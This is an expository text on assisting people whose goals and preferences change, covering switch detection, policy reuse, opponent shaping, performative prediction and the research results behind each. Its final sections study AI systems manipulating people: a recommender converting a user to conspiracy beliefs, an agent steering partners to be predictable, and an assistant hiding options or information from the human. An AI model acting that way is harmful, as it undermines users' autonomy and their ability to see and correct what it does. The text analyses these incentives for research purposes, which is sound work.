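Suppose the person in the two-goal example has goal A and sends ten "A" signals in a row. The assistant assumes the goal never changes, so after ten signals its odds on A are about a million to one. Then the goal switches to B, and every later signal is "B". Each "B" divides the odds by four. The assistant does A for nine more rounds, waits one round when the signals are tied, then does B. Compared with an assistant that is always right, it loses 2 in each of the nine wrong rounds and 0.5 in the round it waits, for a total of 18.5.

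After n matching signals the loss is 2n − 1.5, so after 100 signals it would be 198.5. The assistant needs about as long to unlearn the old goal as it took to learn it. The longer it has helped someone, the more confident it is, so it responds more slowly and loses more when that person's goal changes.

Now suppose the assistant allows a 5% chance that the goal switches between rounds. Before each new signal, it mixes its belief b in goal A with the opposite possibility:

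b⁻ = 0.95 × b + 0.05 × (1 − b)

The assistant then applies Bayes' rule to b⁻ as before. After ten "A" signals, its belief in A is 0.98. The first "B" cuts this belief to 0.78, and the assistant wrongly does A once more. The second cuts it to 0.43, so the assistant waits. The third cuts it to 0.16, so the assistant does B. The loss is 2.5, and it would still be 2.5 if the assistant had seen 100 "A" signals first instead of ten.

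An assistant that allows for changing goals is less confident about people whose goals stay the same. Its belief never rises above about 0.98, however many matching signals arrive. One stray signal cuts it to 0.78, and another within the next three rounds makes the assistant wait. With a constant goal and signals that are right 80% of the time, this assistant earns a little over 0.9 per round in the long run, while one that assumes a constant goal approaches 1.

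| Assumed chance of a switch per round | Belief in A after ten "A" signals | Belief after one "B" | Loss if the goal has switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.999999 | 0.999996 | 18.5 |
| 1% | 0.997 | 0.95 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.5 |

The designer has to choose the switching rate, and no value suits everyone. At 20%, a real switch does little harm to the assistant's performance, but whenever a person with a constant goal makes a mistake, the assistant stops helping them. An assistant could treat the rate as another hidden variable, but it would have to learn the rate mainly from switches, and someone who changes goals once a month provides few. Making a switch equally likely in every round is also a modeling choice, since people often change goals when they finish a task or come back the next day. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) avoids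 setting a rate for opponents in repeated play. Its algorithm adapts to an unknown number of switches by restarting a simpler learner with different settings when the environment may have changed.

### Five responses to change

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts the ways of dealing with a changing agent into five groups, from simplest to most sophisticated. It uses "opponent" for any other agent, even a teammate, and illustrates each group with the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

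- **Ignore.** The learner assumes that the opponent never changes, as in fictitious play. This works against someone who defects 75% of the time in every round. It fails if that opponent takes up *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.
- **Forget.** The learner gives recent evidence more weight, usually without modeling the opponent. In one family of algorithms, called "win or learn fast", it adjusts its policy quickly when it is losing and cautiously when it is winning. Such methods can take a long time to settle.
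- **Respond to target models.** The designer lists the strategies an opponent may use. In a *hidden-mode* model, each strategy is a mode with its own rules, and the opponent moves between modes at random. A later version also draws at random how long each mode lasts. A strategy that is missing from the list leaves the learner with a poor response.
- **Learn models.** The learner builds a model of the opponent from play and builds another after a change. It can reuse an old model if the opponent returns to an old strategy, but the opponent has to stay constant long enough for the learner to model it.
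- **Theory of mind.** The learner assumes that the opponent is reasoning about it, as in an I-POMDP, and pays the same high price in computation. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) combines such reasoning with the detection of switches.

In the two-goal example, an assistant that believes the human's goal is constant ignores changes in that goal. An assistant that allows for switches responds to two target models, one for each goal.

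### How much to forget

The simplest ways to forget old evidence are to discount each observation a little more every round, or to keep only the most recent ones. If the assistant in the two-goal example uses only the last five signals, it acts wrongly for two rounds after the switch and loses 4. With a person whose goal never changes, it earns an average of 0.88 per round, because three or more of the five signals are sometimes wrong. If it uses the last nine, it loses 8 after the switch but earns an average of 0.96 per round when the goal never changes. The survey by Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describes the same trade-off for algorithms that learn from rewards, where a short memory makes estimates less accurate and a long one includes outdated evidence.

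The belief with a 5% switching chance does better than the five-signal memory on both counts. The memory weights all five signals equally and then drops each one entirely, while the belief gradually reduces each signal's weight.

### Detecting the moment of change

An assistant can also use *change-point detection*, which means keeping all its evidence until something suggests a change, then starting again. In the two-goal example, if the assistant starts again from the latest signals whenever two in a row contradict its belief, it loses only 2 after the switch. But with a person whose goal stays the same and who is right 80% of the time, the first false alarm comes after 30 rounds on average. Waiting for three contradictions in a row raises the loss after a switch to 4 but delays the first false alarm to about 155 rounds on average.

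Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off with two simulated agents learning to cooperate. A speaker sees the color of a goal and sends a message. A listener, which sees the landmarks but not the goal, moves toward one of them. Both get the same reward, so they have to work out a code. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers either changed the colors of the landmarks or moved the goal to the landmark farthest from the original one.

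Their detector watches the reward for each episode. It averages the last eight rewards, measures how sharply that average is moving, and compares the latest ten measurements with earlier ones. The test statistic D is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and the detector raises an alarm when

D > √(−ln α / m)

With the researchers' settings, α = 0.0002 and m = 10, the threshold is 0.92 on a scale that ends at 1, so the detector reports a change only when the old and new measurements hardly overlap. The researchers compared the full detector with one that only averaged the rewards and one that used the raw rewards.

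| Change and detector | Delay in episodes | False alarms before the change | Repeated alarms after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal moved, full detector | 251 | 11 | 11 |
| Goal moved, averages only | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Goal moved, raw rewards | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Colors changed, full detector | 262 | 8 | 10 |
| Colors changed, averages only | 52 | 300 | 296 |
| Colors changed, raw rewards | 4,178 (one run of three) | 0.3 | 0 |

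The detector that used only averages had the shortest delays, but it also raised about 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67. At that rate, an alarm would soon follow any change by chance, so the short delays are weak evidence that it detected anything. The full detector's delays are more meaningful because its false alarms were nearly 2,000 episodes apart. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the change was in the task rather than in a partner.

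The assistant in the two-goal example couldn't use this detector because it doesn't see its rewards, but it can check how well it predicts the person's signals. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) describes a method that keeps a running prediction error for the policy it assumes the opponent is using and looks for a better match when the error grows. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) proved in *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* that their method, which also tracks prediction errors, detects switches with high probability.

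### Choosing from a library of policies

After detecting a change, the assistant needs a new response, and people may not wait while it learns one. Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, give the example of a museum display that visitors control by speech and gesture. Visitors differ in speed and in the gestures they use, and they walk away if the display takes too long to adjust. The method prepares its responses in advance:

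1. Before meeting anyone, the system learns a library of policies for known types of task or user. It records how well each policy π does with each type τ.
2. It starts with a prior belief β(τ) over the types.
3. In each episode it picks a policy from the library, weighing the expected score against the chance of finding a better policy.
4. It then observes a signal σ, such as the score, and updates its belief: β′(τ) ∝ P(σ | τ, π) × β(τ).

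One trial therefore also provides information about policies the system hasn't tried. If a visitor responds badly to the fast interface in a way typical of people who do well with the slow one, the system can go straight to the slow one. But the method assumes that the visitor's type stays the same, so the system's belief about the type can become as slow to change as the constant-goal belief.

In *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (2016), Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues adapted the method to opponents that switch strategies. Their version, BPR+, never lets the belief in any known strategy fall to zero. It learns a new model if the rewards stay improbable under every known strategy for several rounds. It also keeps trying other actions after finding a good policy, which they call *drift exploration*.

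They tested BPR+ in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns each player 3, mutual defection earns each 1, and a lone defector earns 4 while the other player gets 0. The opponent played tit-for-tat, Bully (always defect) or Pavlov (cooperate if both players made the same choice in the last round, otherwise defect), and switched strategy halfway through the 100 rounds. BPR+ had models of all three strategies but no information about when the switch would come. They compared it with MDP-CL, which also had the models but explored at random until one matched its observations perfectly, and with WoLF-PHC, a "win or learn fast" algorithm. The table gives average rewards per round over 100 games.

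| Opponent's switch | Perfect knowledge | BPR+ | BPR+ without drift exploration | MDP-CL | WoLF-PHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully to tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Bully to Pavlov | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| Pavlov to tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.09 |
| Pavlov to Bully | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.51 |
| Tit-for-tat to Bully | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 1.65 | 1.34 |
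| Tit-for-tat to Pavlov | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.81 | 2.08 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2.23 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.60 |

When the opponent switched from tit-for-tat to Bully, BPR+ detected the change within 3 rounds, while MDP-CL took more than 30 to reach the best reward. Without drift exploration, BPR+ never detected the switch from Bully to tit-for-tat. The best response to Bully is to defect, and tit-for-tat answers defection with defection, so the two opponents looked identical. The agent kept earning about 1 per round when it could have earned 3 by cooperating. Drift exploration mostly solved this but slightly lowered the reward against most of the other opponents.

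In another test, BPR+ started without a model of Bully. The opponent switched to Bully in round 100, and BPR+ had learned a response by about round 160. When the opponent returned to Bully in round 300, BPR+ needed only about 3 rounds to respond. These opponents followed simple rules without mistakes, which makes their strategies much easier to recognize than people's.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Stationary Policies*, applied policy reuse to people. In Overcooked, they defined a few tasks a partner might be doing, such as putting onions in a pot or delivering soup, and trained a helper for each. Earlier versions of policy reuse updated the belief about the partner's task mainly from the final score, which is too late if someone switches tasks during a game. Their version also updates this belief at every step from the partner's most recent actions, so it can change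 helpers immediately. If the partner picks up the finished soup, the agent puts down the dish it was holding and fetches onions.

With simulated partners that switched tasks between or during games, this agent usually scored higher than three agents that each used a single policy. The researchers also tested it with 25 volunteers, most of them new to the game, divided among four kitchens. It scored significantly higher in nine of the twelve comparisons. However, each kitchen had only about six volunteers, and nobody measured when they switched tasks, so the study doesn't show how much of the advantage came from tracking changes.

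The agent did best when it remembered the last 20 actions, rather than 5, 10 or 50. It also needed an "others" category for behavior that fitted none of the defined tasks, which the researchers represented with a partner that acts at random. In one kitchen, an agent with three defined tasks and low-skilled partners earned an average reward of 669 with this category and 40 without it. The difference was small with highly skilled partners. An assistant that allows for switching can still fail badly if people switch to something outside its defined tasks.

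### Learned types and changes during a task

A handwritten list of types takes time to make and may miss some. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) learns the types from recordings of simulated players. A neural network compresses each recording into a short list of numbers, an *embedding*, and uses it to predict the player's next actions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar embeddings, and the researchers train an agent to work with partners generated from each cluster.

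During play, each cluster predicts the partner's next action, and clusters that predict badly lose weight. A method called *fixed share* then redistributes a small part α of the total weight among all the clusters, so that a neglected one can recover quickly. This does the same job as the 5% switching chance in the two-goal example. Over T steps with N clusters, suppose the best cluster stays the same within each of m stretches but can differ between them. The agent's extra loss, compared with using the best cluster in each stretch, then grows at most in proportion to

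√(T × (m ln N + m ln(T/m)))

With five clusters and 1,000 steps, going from one stretch to four less than doubles this limit. But the guarantee holds only for the best value of α, which depends on how often the partner switches, so the designer still has to guess the rate of change. The agent did better than existing methods with new human and simulated partners in a harder version of Overcooked.

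Other agents learn to adjust without explicit types. *CooT* (2025) uses a record of recent games as its context. In one test, each partner preferred to keep moving, to stand still or to avoid picking up dishes, and the researchers switched the agent to a partner with a different preference. The agent needed an average of 3.67 games, and never more than six, to do as well as if it had played with the new partner all along. Each switch came between games, which is easier to adjust to than a change during one.

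In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) replaced an agent's partner partway through a game. They did this at a random point in half the training games. In the tests, they made the switch at halftime, replacing a partner that was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving with one that had the opposite skills, or the reverse. The agent had a general-purpose memory but no separate model of its partner. In related experiments without replacements, the researchers could read a partner's speed at each job from this memory, and more accurately if the agent had been able to assign the jobs.

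A partner who drifts has no single moment of change to detect. In *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) object that most earlier methods assume a constant policy between switches, while an agent that keeps learning never stops changing. Their model summarizes each episode and uses the sequence of summaries to predict how the opponent will play next. In a simulated game where a defender keeps an attacker from a goal, it predicted the attacker better than the same model without this component. For changes in a known aspect of behavior, *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity* (2026) describes the other agent by a set of adjustable numbers. When these change, the method starts from a policy that worked well for the old values.

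### Telling the causes of a change apart

An assistant can detect that someone's behavior has changed without knowing why. Suppose the person in the two-goal example sends ten "A" signals and then starts sending "B". Their goal may have switched. They may still want A but have swapped the signals, perhaps after using another program with the opposite convention. Or they may still want A but be too tired to signal carefully.

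| What has changed | Chance that the next signal is "B" | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is now B | 0.8 | B |
| The person reverses the signals | 0.8 | A |
| The person signals at random | 0.5 | A |

No number of signals can distinguish a new goal from a reversed convention, as with the reliable and contrary people earlier. The two changes call for opposite actions, so the assistant's choice depends entirely on which change is more likely under its prior. Random signaling is easier to distinguish. Five "B" signals in a row are about ten times as likely after a change of goal as under random signaling, but three "B" signals and two "A" signals are 1.5 times as likely under random signaling.

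An assistant that allows only for switches of goal will mistake careless signals for changes of goal. If the person keeps goal A but signals at random, this assistant will eventually do A and B equally often. The constant-goal assistant, with its lead of ten "A" signals, would keep doing A for more than 200 rounds about half the time. Its slowness to update helps when the person's skill declines, although it lost 18.5 this way when the goal changed.

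Richer behavior can provide more clues, but the same problem remains. A cooking partner who stops chopping onions may want a different dish, may have become slower at chopping, or may have decided to leave the onions to the assistant. As with Bully and tit-for-tat in BPR+, the assistant may have to act differently to find out. It could put a knife and an onion in front of the partner and see whether they chop slowly, refuse, or pass the onion back. Asking the partner directly can also help, if the meaning of their answer hasn't changed as well.

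## Humans who learn from the assistant and are changed by it

A cook who gets tired makes more mistakes whatever the assistant does, but an assistant can also cause people to change. If it orders a dish someone has never tried, they find out whether they like it. Someone who gets good results from detailed instructions starts to write longer ones. After months of recommendations, a person may want different things. In each case, the assistant's actions affect the behavior it must respond to later.

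### People who are still learning what they like

A *multi-armed bandit* is a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options without knowing their average rewards. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the player has an assistant, and each round has three steps:

1. The human suggests an option, based on the rewards so far.
2. The assistant picks that option or a different one.
3. The human sees which option the assistant picked and what reward it gave. The assistant never sees the reward.

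The options themselves don't change, only the human's estimates of them.

Someone who already knows the best option is easy to help. Suppose they suggest it 80% of the time and the only other option 20% of the time. An assistant that always picks the most frequent suggestion so far has a total expected loss of at most

(μ* − μ) / (√0.8 − √0.2)² = 5 × (μ* − μ)

where μ* and μ are the average rewards of the better and the worse option. The limit holds however long the game lasts.

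The same assistant can fail permanently with a *greedy* learner, who always suggests whichever option looks best so far. Suppose someone's usual lunch is worth 0.45 to them. A new dish is worth 1 when it is good, which is 80% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The person doesn't know this and expects 0.5, so they suggest the new dish and the assistant orders it. If that first dish is bad, which happens one time in five, their estimate falls to 0.33 and they go back to suggesting the usual lunch. If the assistant follows the most frequent suggestion, and the latest one when there is a tie, it never orders the new dish again. The person then has no chance to correct their estimate, and each lunch is worth 0.35 less on average than it could be. After 100 days, the assistant has seen 99 suggestions for the usual lunch and one for the new dish, and it cannot tell that all 99 resulted from a single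 bad meal.

A greedy learner can also get stuck without an assistant, so this assistant didn't cause the mistake, but a different one could have corrected it. An assistant that ordered the new dish on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would order it only ten times in the first 1,000 days, and the person's estimate would keep improving. In general, the assistant has to keep trying every option, ever more rarely, and otherwise follow the human's most frequent suggestion. The paper proves that this approach works whenever the human suggests the option with the best average to date more often than any other option.

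The researchers also trained neural networks to assist simulated learners over 50 rounds with four options, each giving a reward of 1 or 0. The table shows how much higher the total reward was with the assistant than without it.

| How the human learns | Assistant knows how the human learns | Assistant assumes the human already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
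| Repeats an option after a 1, switches after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favors options it is unsure about, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, an assistant that ignored learning was worse than having no assistant. (The loss of 0.71 in the last row reflects imperfect training, since an assistant that copied every suggestion would have done no harm.) Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm: the learner in the first row did better with the assistant trained for it than with no assistant, but worse with those trained for the other four learners.

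The learner who does best alone is not always the easiest to help. The learner in the second row plays the game poorly alone, but with help it did almost as well as the best unassisted learner. Its choice to repeat or switch reveals whether the last reward was a 1 or a 0, so the assistant effectively sees every reward. Across 12 ways of learning, learners whose early suggestions revealed more about the best option lost less with assistance.

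In another version of the game, the assistant could either choose an option itself or let the human choose. It learned to try the options on the human's behalf first, then watch what they chose, and finally stick with their favorite. If the human already knew what they liked, the assistant would have no reason to start by exploring.

All these simulated learners follow fixed policies with memory, so helping them is still an assistance POMDP. Its hidden state is the true rewards and what the human has learned about those rewards.

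Little AI safety research has built on the assistive bandit. It shows that human learning matters but gives designers no practical way to account for it, because its simulated people follow simple rules and its assistants are trained with general-purpose methods. Assistance games in general also proved hard to apply to large models. By 2022, the standard method was to train a model of people's preferences and then train an AI to score well on it. That method has no human acting alongside the AI and does not explicitly represent people's uncertainty about what they want.

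People can also forget what they have learned. *More Than Irrational* models someone who looks at an object in one room and then must walk to the matching object at one end of a corridor. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability d. The person bases their belief on the memories that remain, so it can change even when they see nothing new. They then do what seems best. With d = 0, they look once and walk to the right end. At 0.4 they look several times before leaving, and at 0.7 they forget on the way and go back to check. At 1 they guess without looking.

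An assistant that assumed perfect memory would have to treat the trip back as a slip or a change of goal. An assistant with a model of forgetting could estimate d by watching the person. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps, although in one run it was slow to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6. The trained assistant rarely intervened when d was 0.3 or less. It gave moderately forgetful people more reminders of what they had seen. When d was 0.9 or more, it relied more on direct advice, because people would forget a reminder almost immediately. The simulated people forgot exactly as the model assumed, and the researchers say that real people are probably more complicated.

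### Planning for the partner's next strategy

An assistant can change a person's belief about a fact, as a reminder does, but it can also change how the person treats it in future. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that slows down to hold back the traffic behind it. The first time, a human driver slows down too, but if the car seems to have had no reason to slow, the driver overtakes it the next time.

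Their model gives the partner a hidden strategy z_i that stays constant during interaction i and may change before the next one:

z_{i+1} ~ f(· | z_i, τ_i)

Here τ_i is the record of the last interaction. Because f depends on τ_i, the agent's behavior in one interaction affects which partner it will meet in the next. The agent therefore maximizes its discounted reward over all interactions, and may accept less reward now in return for a more useful partner later.

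Suppose the responsive users in the two-goal example have a new goal every round, and their signals are right 90% of the time if the assistant acted on the previous signal and 70% of the time if it waited. If the users start out careless, an assistant that considers only the current round waits forever. An assistant that plans across rounds acts immediately. It earns 0.1 less than it would by waiting in the first round, but then earns 0.8 in each later round.

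Xie and colleagues' agent learns to predict its partner's next strategy from the last interaction, without ever observing a strategy directly. In one simulation, it had to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moved clockwise if the agent had finished inside the circle and counterclockwise if it had finished outside. An agent that only predicted the target's position reached it every time. The agent that planned ahead deliberately stopped short or overshot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point.

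The researchers then had two robot arms play air hockey. The attacking robot always aimed away from where the defender had last blocked. The defender learned to block 91% of shots, compared with 44% for a standard algorithm. When it received a bonus for blocks on the left, it got the attacker to aim left 41% of the time, instead of about a third. Against one human expert, a version that predicted strategies without trying to influence them blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard algorithm. The influencing version was too brittle to play against people, so it has been shown to steer only machines.

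*RILI* (2022) made the partner harder to model than in earlier work, because the way the partner reacts has a 1% chance of changing after each interaction. *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) gives the agent an extra reward when its partner's strategy stays the same, because a stable partner is easier to respond to. In an assistance game, such a reward would encourage the assistant to make people predictable whether or not that was good for them.

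*Opponent shaping* applies the same idea to a partner who learns in small steps. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the best-known method, LOLA. Let x and y be the settings of the two agents' policies, and L₁ and L₂ their losses. As *Proximal Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) writes it, agent 1 minimizes

L₁(x, y − η × ∂L₂/∂y)

where η is the size of agent 2's learning step. The step depends on x, so agent 1 takes into account how its own policy affects what agent 2 learns. This restores, one step ahead, the response that a planner with a fixed human leaves out.

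In the two-goal example, let x again be the probability that the assistant acts on the first signal, and let q be the person's accuracy. The average reward is 0.5(1 − x) + x(2q − 1). At q = 0.7, the reward falls by 0.1 per unit of x, so an assistant that treats the person as fixed will act less often. But accuracy matters more to the person when the assistant acts more often. With x = 0.5 and η = 0.05, the person's next learning step raises q to 0.75. When the assistant accounts for how x affects this step, the reward rises by 0.1 per unit of x, so the assistant will act more often.

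LOLA was designed for self-interested agents. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents usually learn tit-for-tat and so cooperate. However, each assumes that the other is a simple learner who isn't trying to influence anyone, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behavior as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. A person who deliberately trains their assistant would also violate LOLA's assumption.

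### Retraining on people who respond

A developer can unintentionally influence users by retraining an assistant on data from people who had adapted to the previous version. Researchers call a prediction *performative* if using it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) studies what happens when a developer keeps retraining.

Let m be the settings of a model, and D(m) the distribution of data that people produce once the model is in use. Each retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss on the latest data:

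m_{t+1} = argmin over m of E[loss(m, z)], with z drawn from D(m_t)

A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it gives rise to leads back to the same model. Three numbers determine whether the process is sure to reach one:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, is the most that the data shift for each unit of change in the model.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is the least that the loss curves upward around its lowest point.
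- β, the *smoothness*, is the fastest that the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most βε, which moves the lowest point by at most βε/γ. The condition keeps this fraction below 1, so each retraining changes the model less than the one before.

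Without this condition, retraining is not guaranteed to converge. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that even retraining in small steps can fail to converge once ε reaches γ/β. If the loss isn't strongly convex, retraining can fail however weakly people respond. The theory also assumes that people respond only to the current model, so it doesn't cover habits left over from the previous one.

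Convergence can still be bad for users. Let m be the weight that an assistant gives to its users' signals, from 0 to 1, and let z be how informative the signals are. Suppose the loss is m²/2 − zm, so that γ and β are both 1 and the best weight for given signals is m = z. People make less effort when the assistant gives their signals less weight, so z = 0.8m. The sensitivity is 0.8, which is below 1, so retraining converges. From a starting weight of 1, the developer measures z = 0.8 and lowers the weight to 0.8. People then make less effort, and the next weight is 0.64. After five retrainings the weight is 0.33, and the benefit (the loss with its sign reversed) has fallen from 0.30 to 0.03. With further retraining, the weight approaches 0, where the assistant ignores its users' signals and users have stopped trying. Each retraining set the best weight for the latest data, but leaving the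 weight at 1 would have kept the benefit at 0.30.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the worst one available once people's responses count. In its example, retraining leads to that worst model whenever ε is between half of γ/β and γ/β, a range that includes 0.8 here. The paper also repeats an earlier proof that every stable model lies within a certain distance of the best one. That distance shrinks in proportion to ε, so retraining is safest when people barely respond to it.

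Sometimes no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that this can happen when a system acts only if a prediction crosses a threshold, because people's behavior may then jump. In the two-goal example, the users who grow careless once the assistant acts drop from 80% accuracy to 70%. The assistant starts to act when the developer retrains it on careful users, then goes back to waiting when the developer retrains it on careless ones. It alternates forever and averages 0.45 in the first round, less than the 0.5 it would get by always waiting.

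One large experiment measured how much people's changes in prompting contribute to the results when a model improves. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture as closely as possible by writing at least ten prompts for an image generator. Each person used DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model that silently rewrote the prompts, without being told which. People with the plain version of DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer on average than people with DALL-E 2 did, and the difference grew with each attempt.

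The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's generator. The table gives the gain in similarity to the picture, compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Whose prompts | Generator | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 users | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |

About half the improvement came from DALL-E 3 itself and half from people's new prompts. A developer who tested DALL-E 3 only on recorded DALL-E 2 prompts would have missed the improvement from the new prompts. Automatic rewriting removed 58% of the improvement, partly because the language model often added details to the prompts or changed their meaning.

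The total improvement was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, and the estimate of the users' share is imprecise. People also adapted within 25 minutes just by looking at the images, so a fixed policy with memory could describe what they did. But nobody could have learned that policy from DALL-E 2 users alone, because none of them had seen what DALL-E 3 could do with a longer prompt.

### When the assistant can change what people want

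In the lunch example, the new dish is good 80% of the time whatever the person believes, so there is a fixed standard for judging the assistant's influence. That standard is gone if the assistant can change the person's tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore move the reward parameter θ into the part of the model that changes:

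P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

In a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, θ stands for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate what happens, including their beliefs, emotions and preferences. The same event can be good under one θ and bad under another, so the designer has to decide which θ to judge it by.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob as he is now would never want to see them and rates each showing at −100. Once he has seen them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more and rates each showing at +100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each showing. The total is −100 after the first showing, 0 after the second and +100 after the third, so if the system plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

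Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where θ has two possible values and the change between them is irreversible. If the long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gets a good rating now but makes people distrust later recommendations, so a system will choose it if it plans only one step ahead but not if it plans further.

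The researchers compared eight objectives that a designer might choose, and found a drawback in each:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards the system for converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
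| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them improve beyond that, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
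| Privileged reward | A version of the person that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Often permits nothing but inaction |

A system that optimizes a person's initial reward gains nothing from changing their later evaluations, because it never uses them. But the person's goal may require a change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wishes will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it, even though he now rates every step at −10.

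The mathematics can't settle which objective is right, because Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. They take some comfort that people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Their examples are tiny and assume that the designer knows every possible θ and how it changes, which a real designer would also have to learn.

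The fixed-policy model prevents deliberate influence only while the assistant learns nothing from how people respond over time. An assistant that gets all its predictions from such a model can't plan how to change a person. But Carroll and colleagues argue that leaving influence out of the model is no solution for systems that learn from real people. A recommender that learns by trial and error from clicks can discover that certain content makes people click more later, even if nobody gave it a concept of preferences. Without influence in their model, its designers couldn't describe what it was doing, let alone forbid it.

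### When a helpful assistant shows people less

An assistant can also influence people through what it lets them see. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* examines whether an assistant that shares the human's reward ever has a reason to hide information. An action *interferes* with observation if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the reward but given the human more information. The paper finds three incentives to interfere.

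The assistant may interfere with what a person sees because it has no other way to convey something it knows. Suppose someone asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with their other software. If it can't send a message, its best action is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. The person then picks a version that works, even if they assume the list is complete. If they know how the assistant filters, they learn more from the short list than they would from the full one. The paper proves that with a free and unlimited channel from the assistant to the human, the pair can always do equally well without interference. But real messages take time to read, and people can misunderstand them.

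The assistant may also interfere with what the human sees in order to learn what the human wants. Suppose someone has to choose between two computers, both suited to general work. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics or for general work, and only a little about the brand of processor. If they see the true options, their choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the assistant makes one computer look like a graphics machine, their choice reveals whether they prefer graphics or general work, and the assistant can use that in later decisions. This incentive depends on the human simply picking whichever option looks better. A human who played a best response could signal their preference through an agreed code, and one who could send messages could tell the assistant directly.

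The last incentive arises because people make more mistakes when less seems to be at stake. Suppose one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so a human who reads the summary values that setting at 4. The human picks each setting with probability proportional to e raised to its expected value.

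| What the assistant shows | Chance of picking the better setting | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 73% if it is worth 1, 99.9% if it is worth 7 | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |

The summary is slightly better because the reader takes more care when the better setting is worth only 1. Neither side has private information here, so a better message channel would not remove the incentive.

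In a simulation, the human chose among five products and the assistant could hide some of them. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The human saw the first number for every product, and the assistant saw the second for some of them. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounted to making the choice itself. With a more careful human, the assistant had to weigh the benefit of steering them away from bad products against the risk of hiding good ones. Hiding products helped more when the assistant knew more that the human didn't, and it only did harm when the assistant knew nothing extra.

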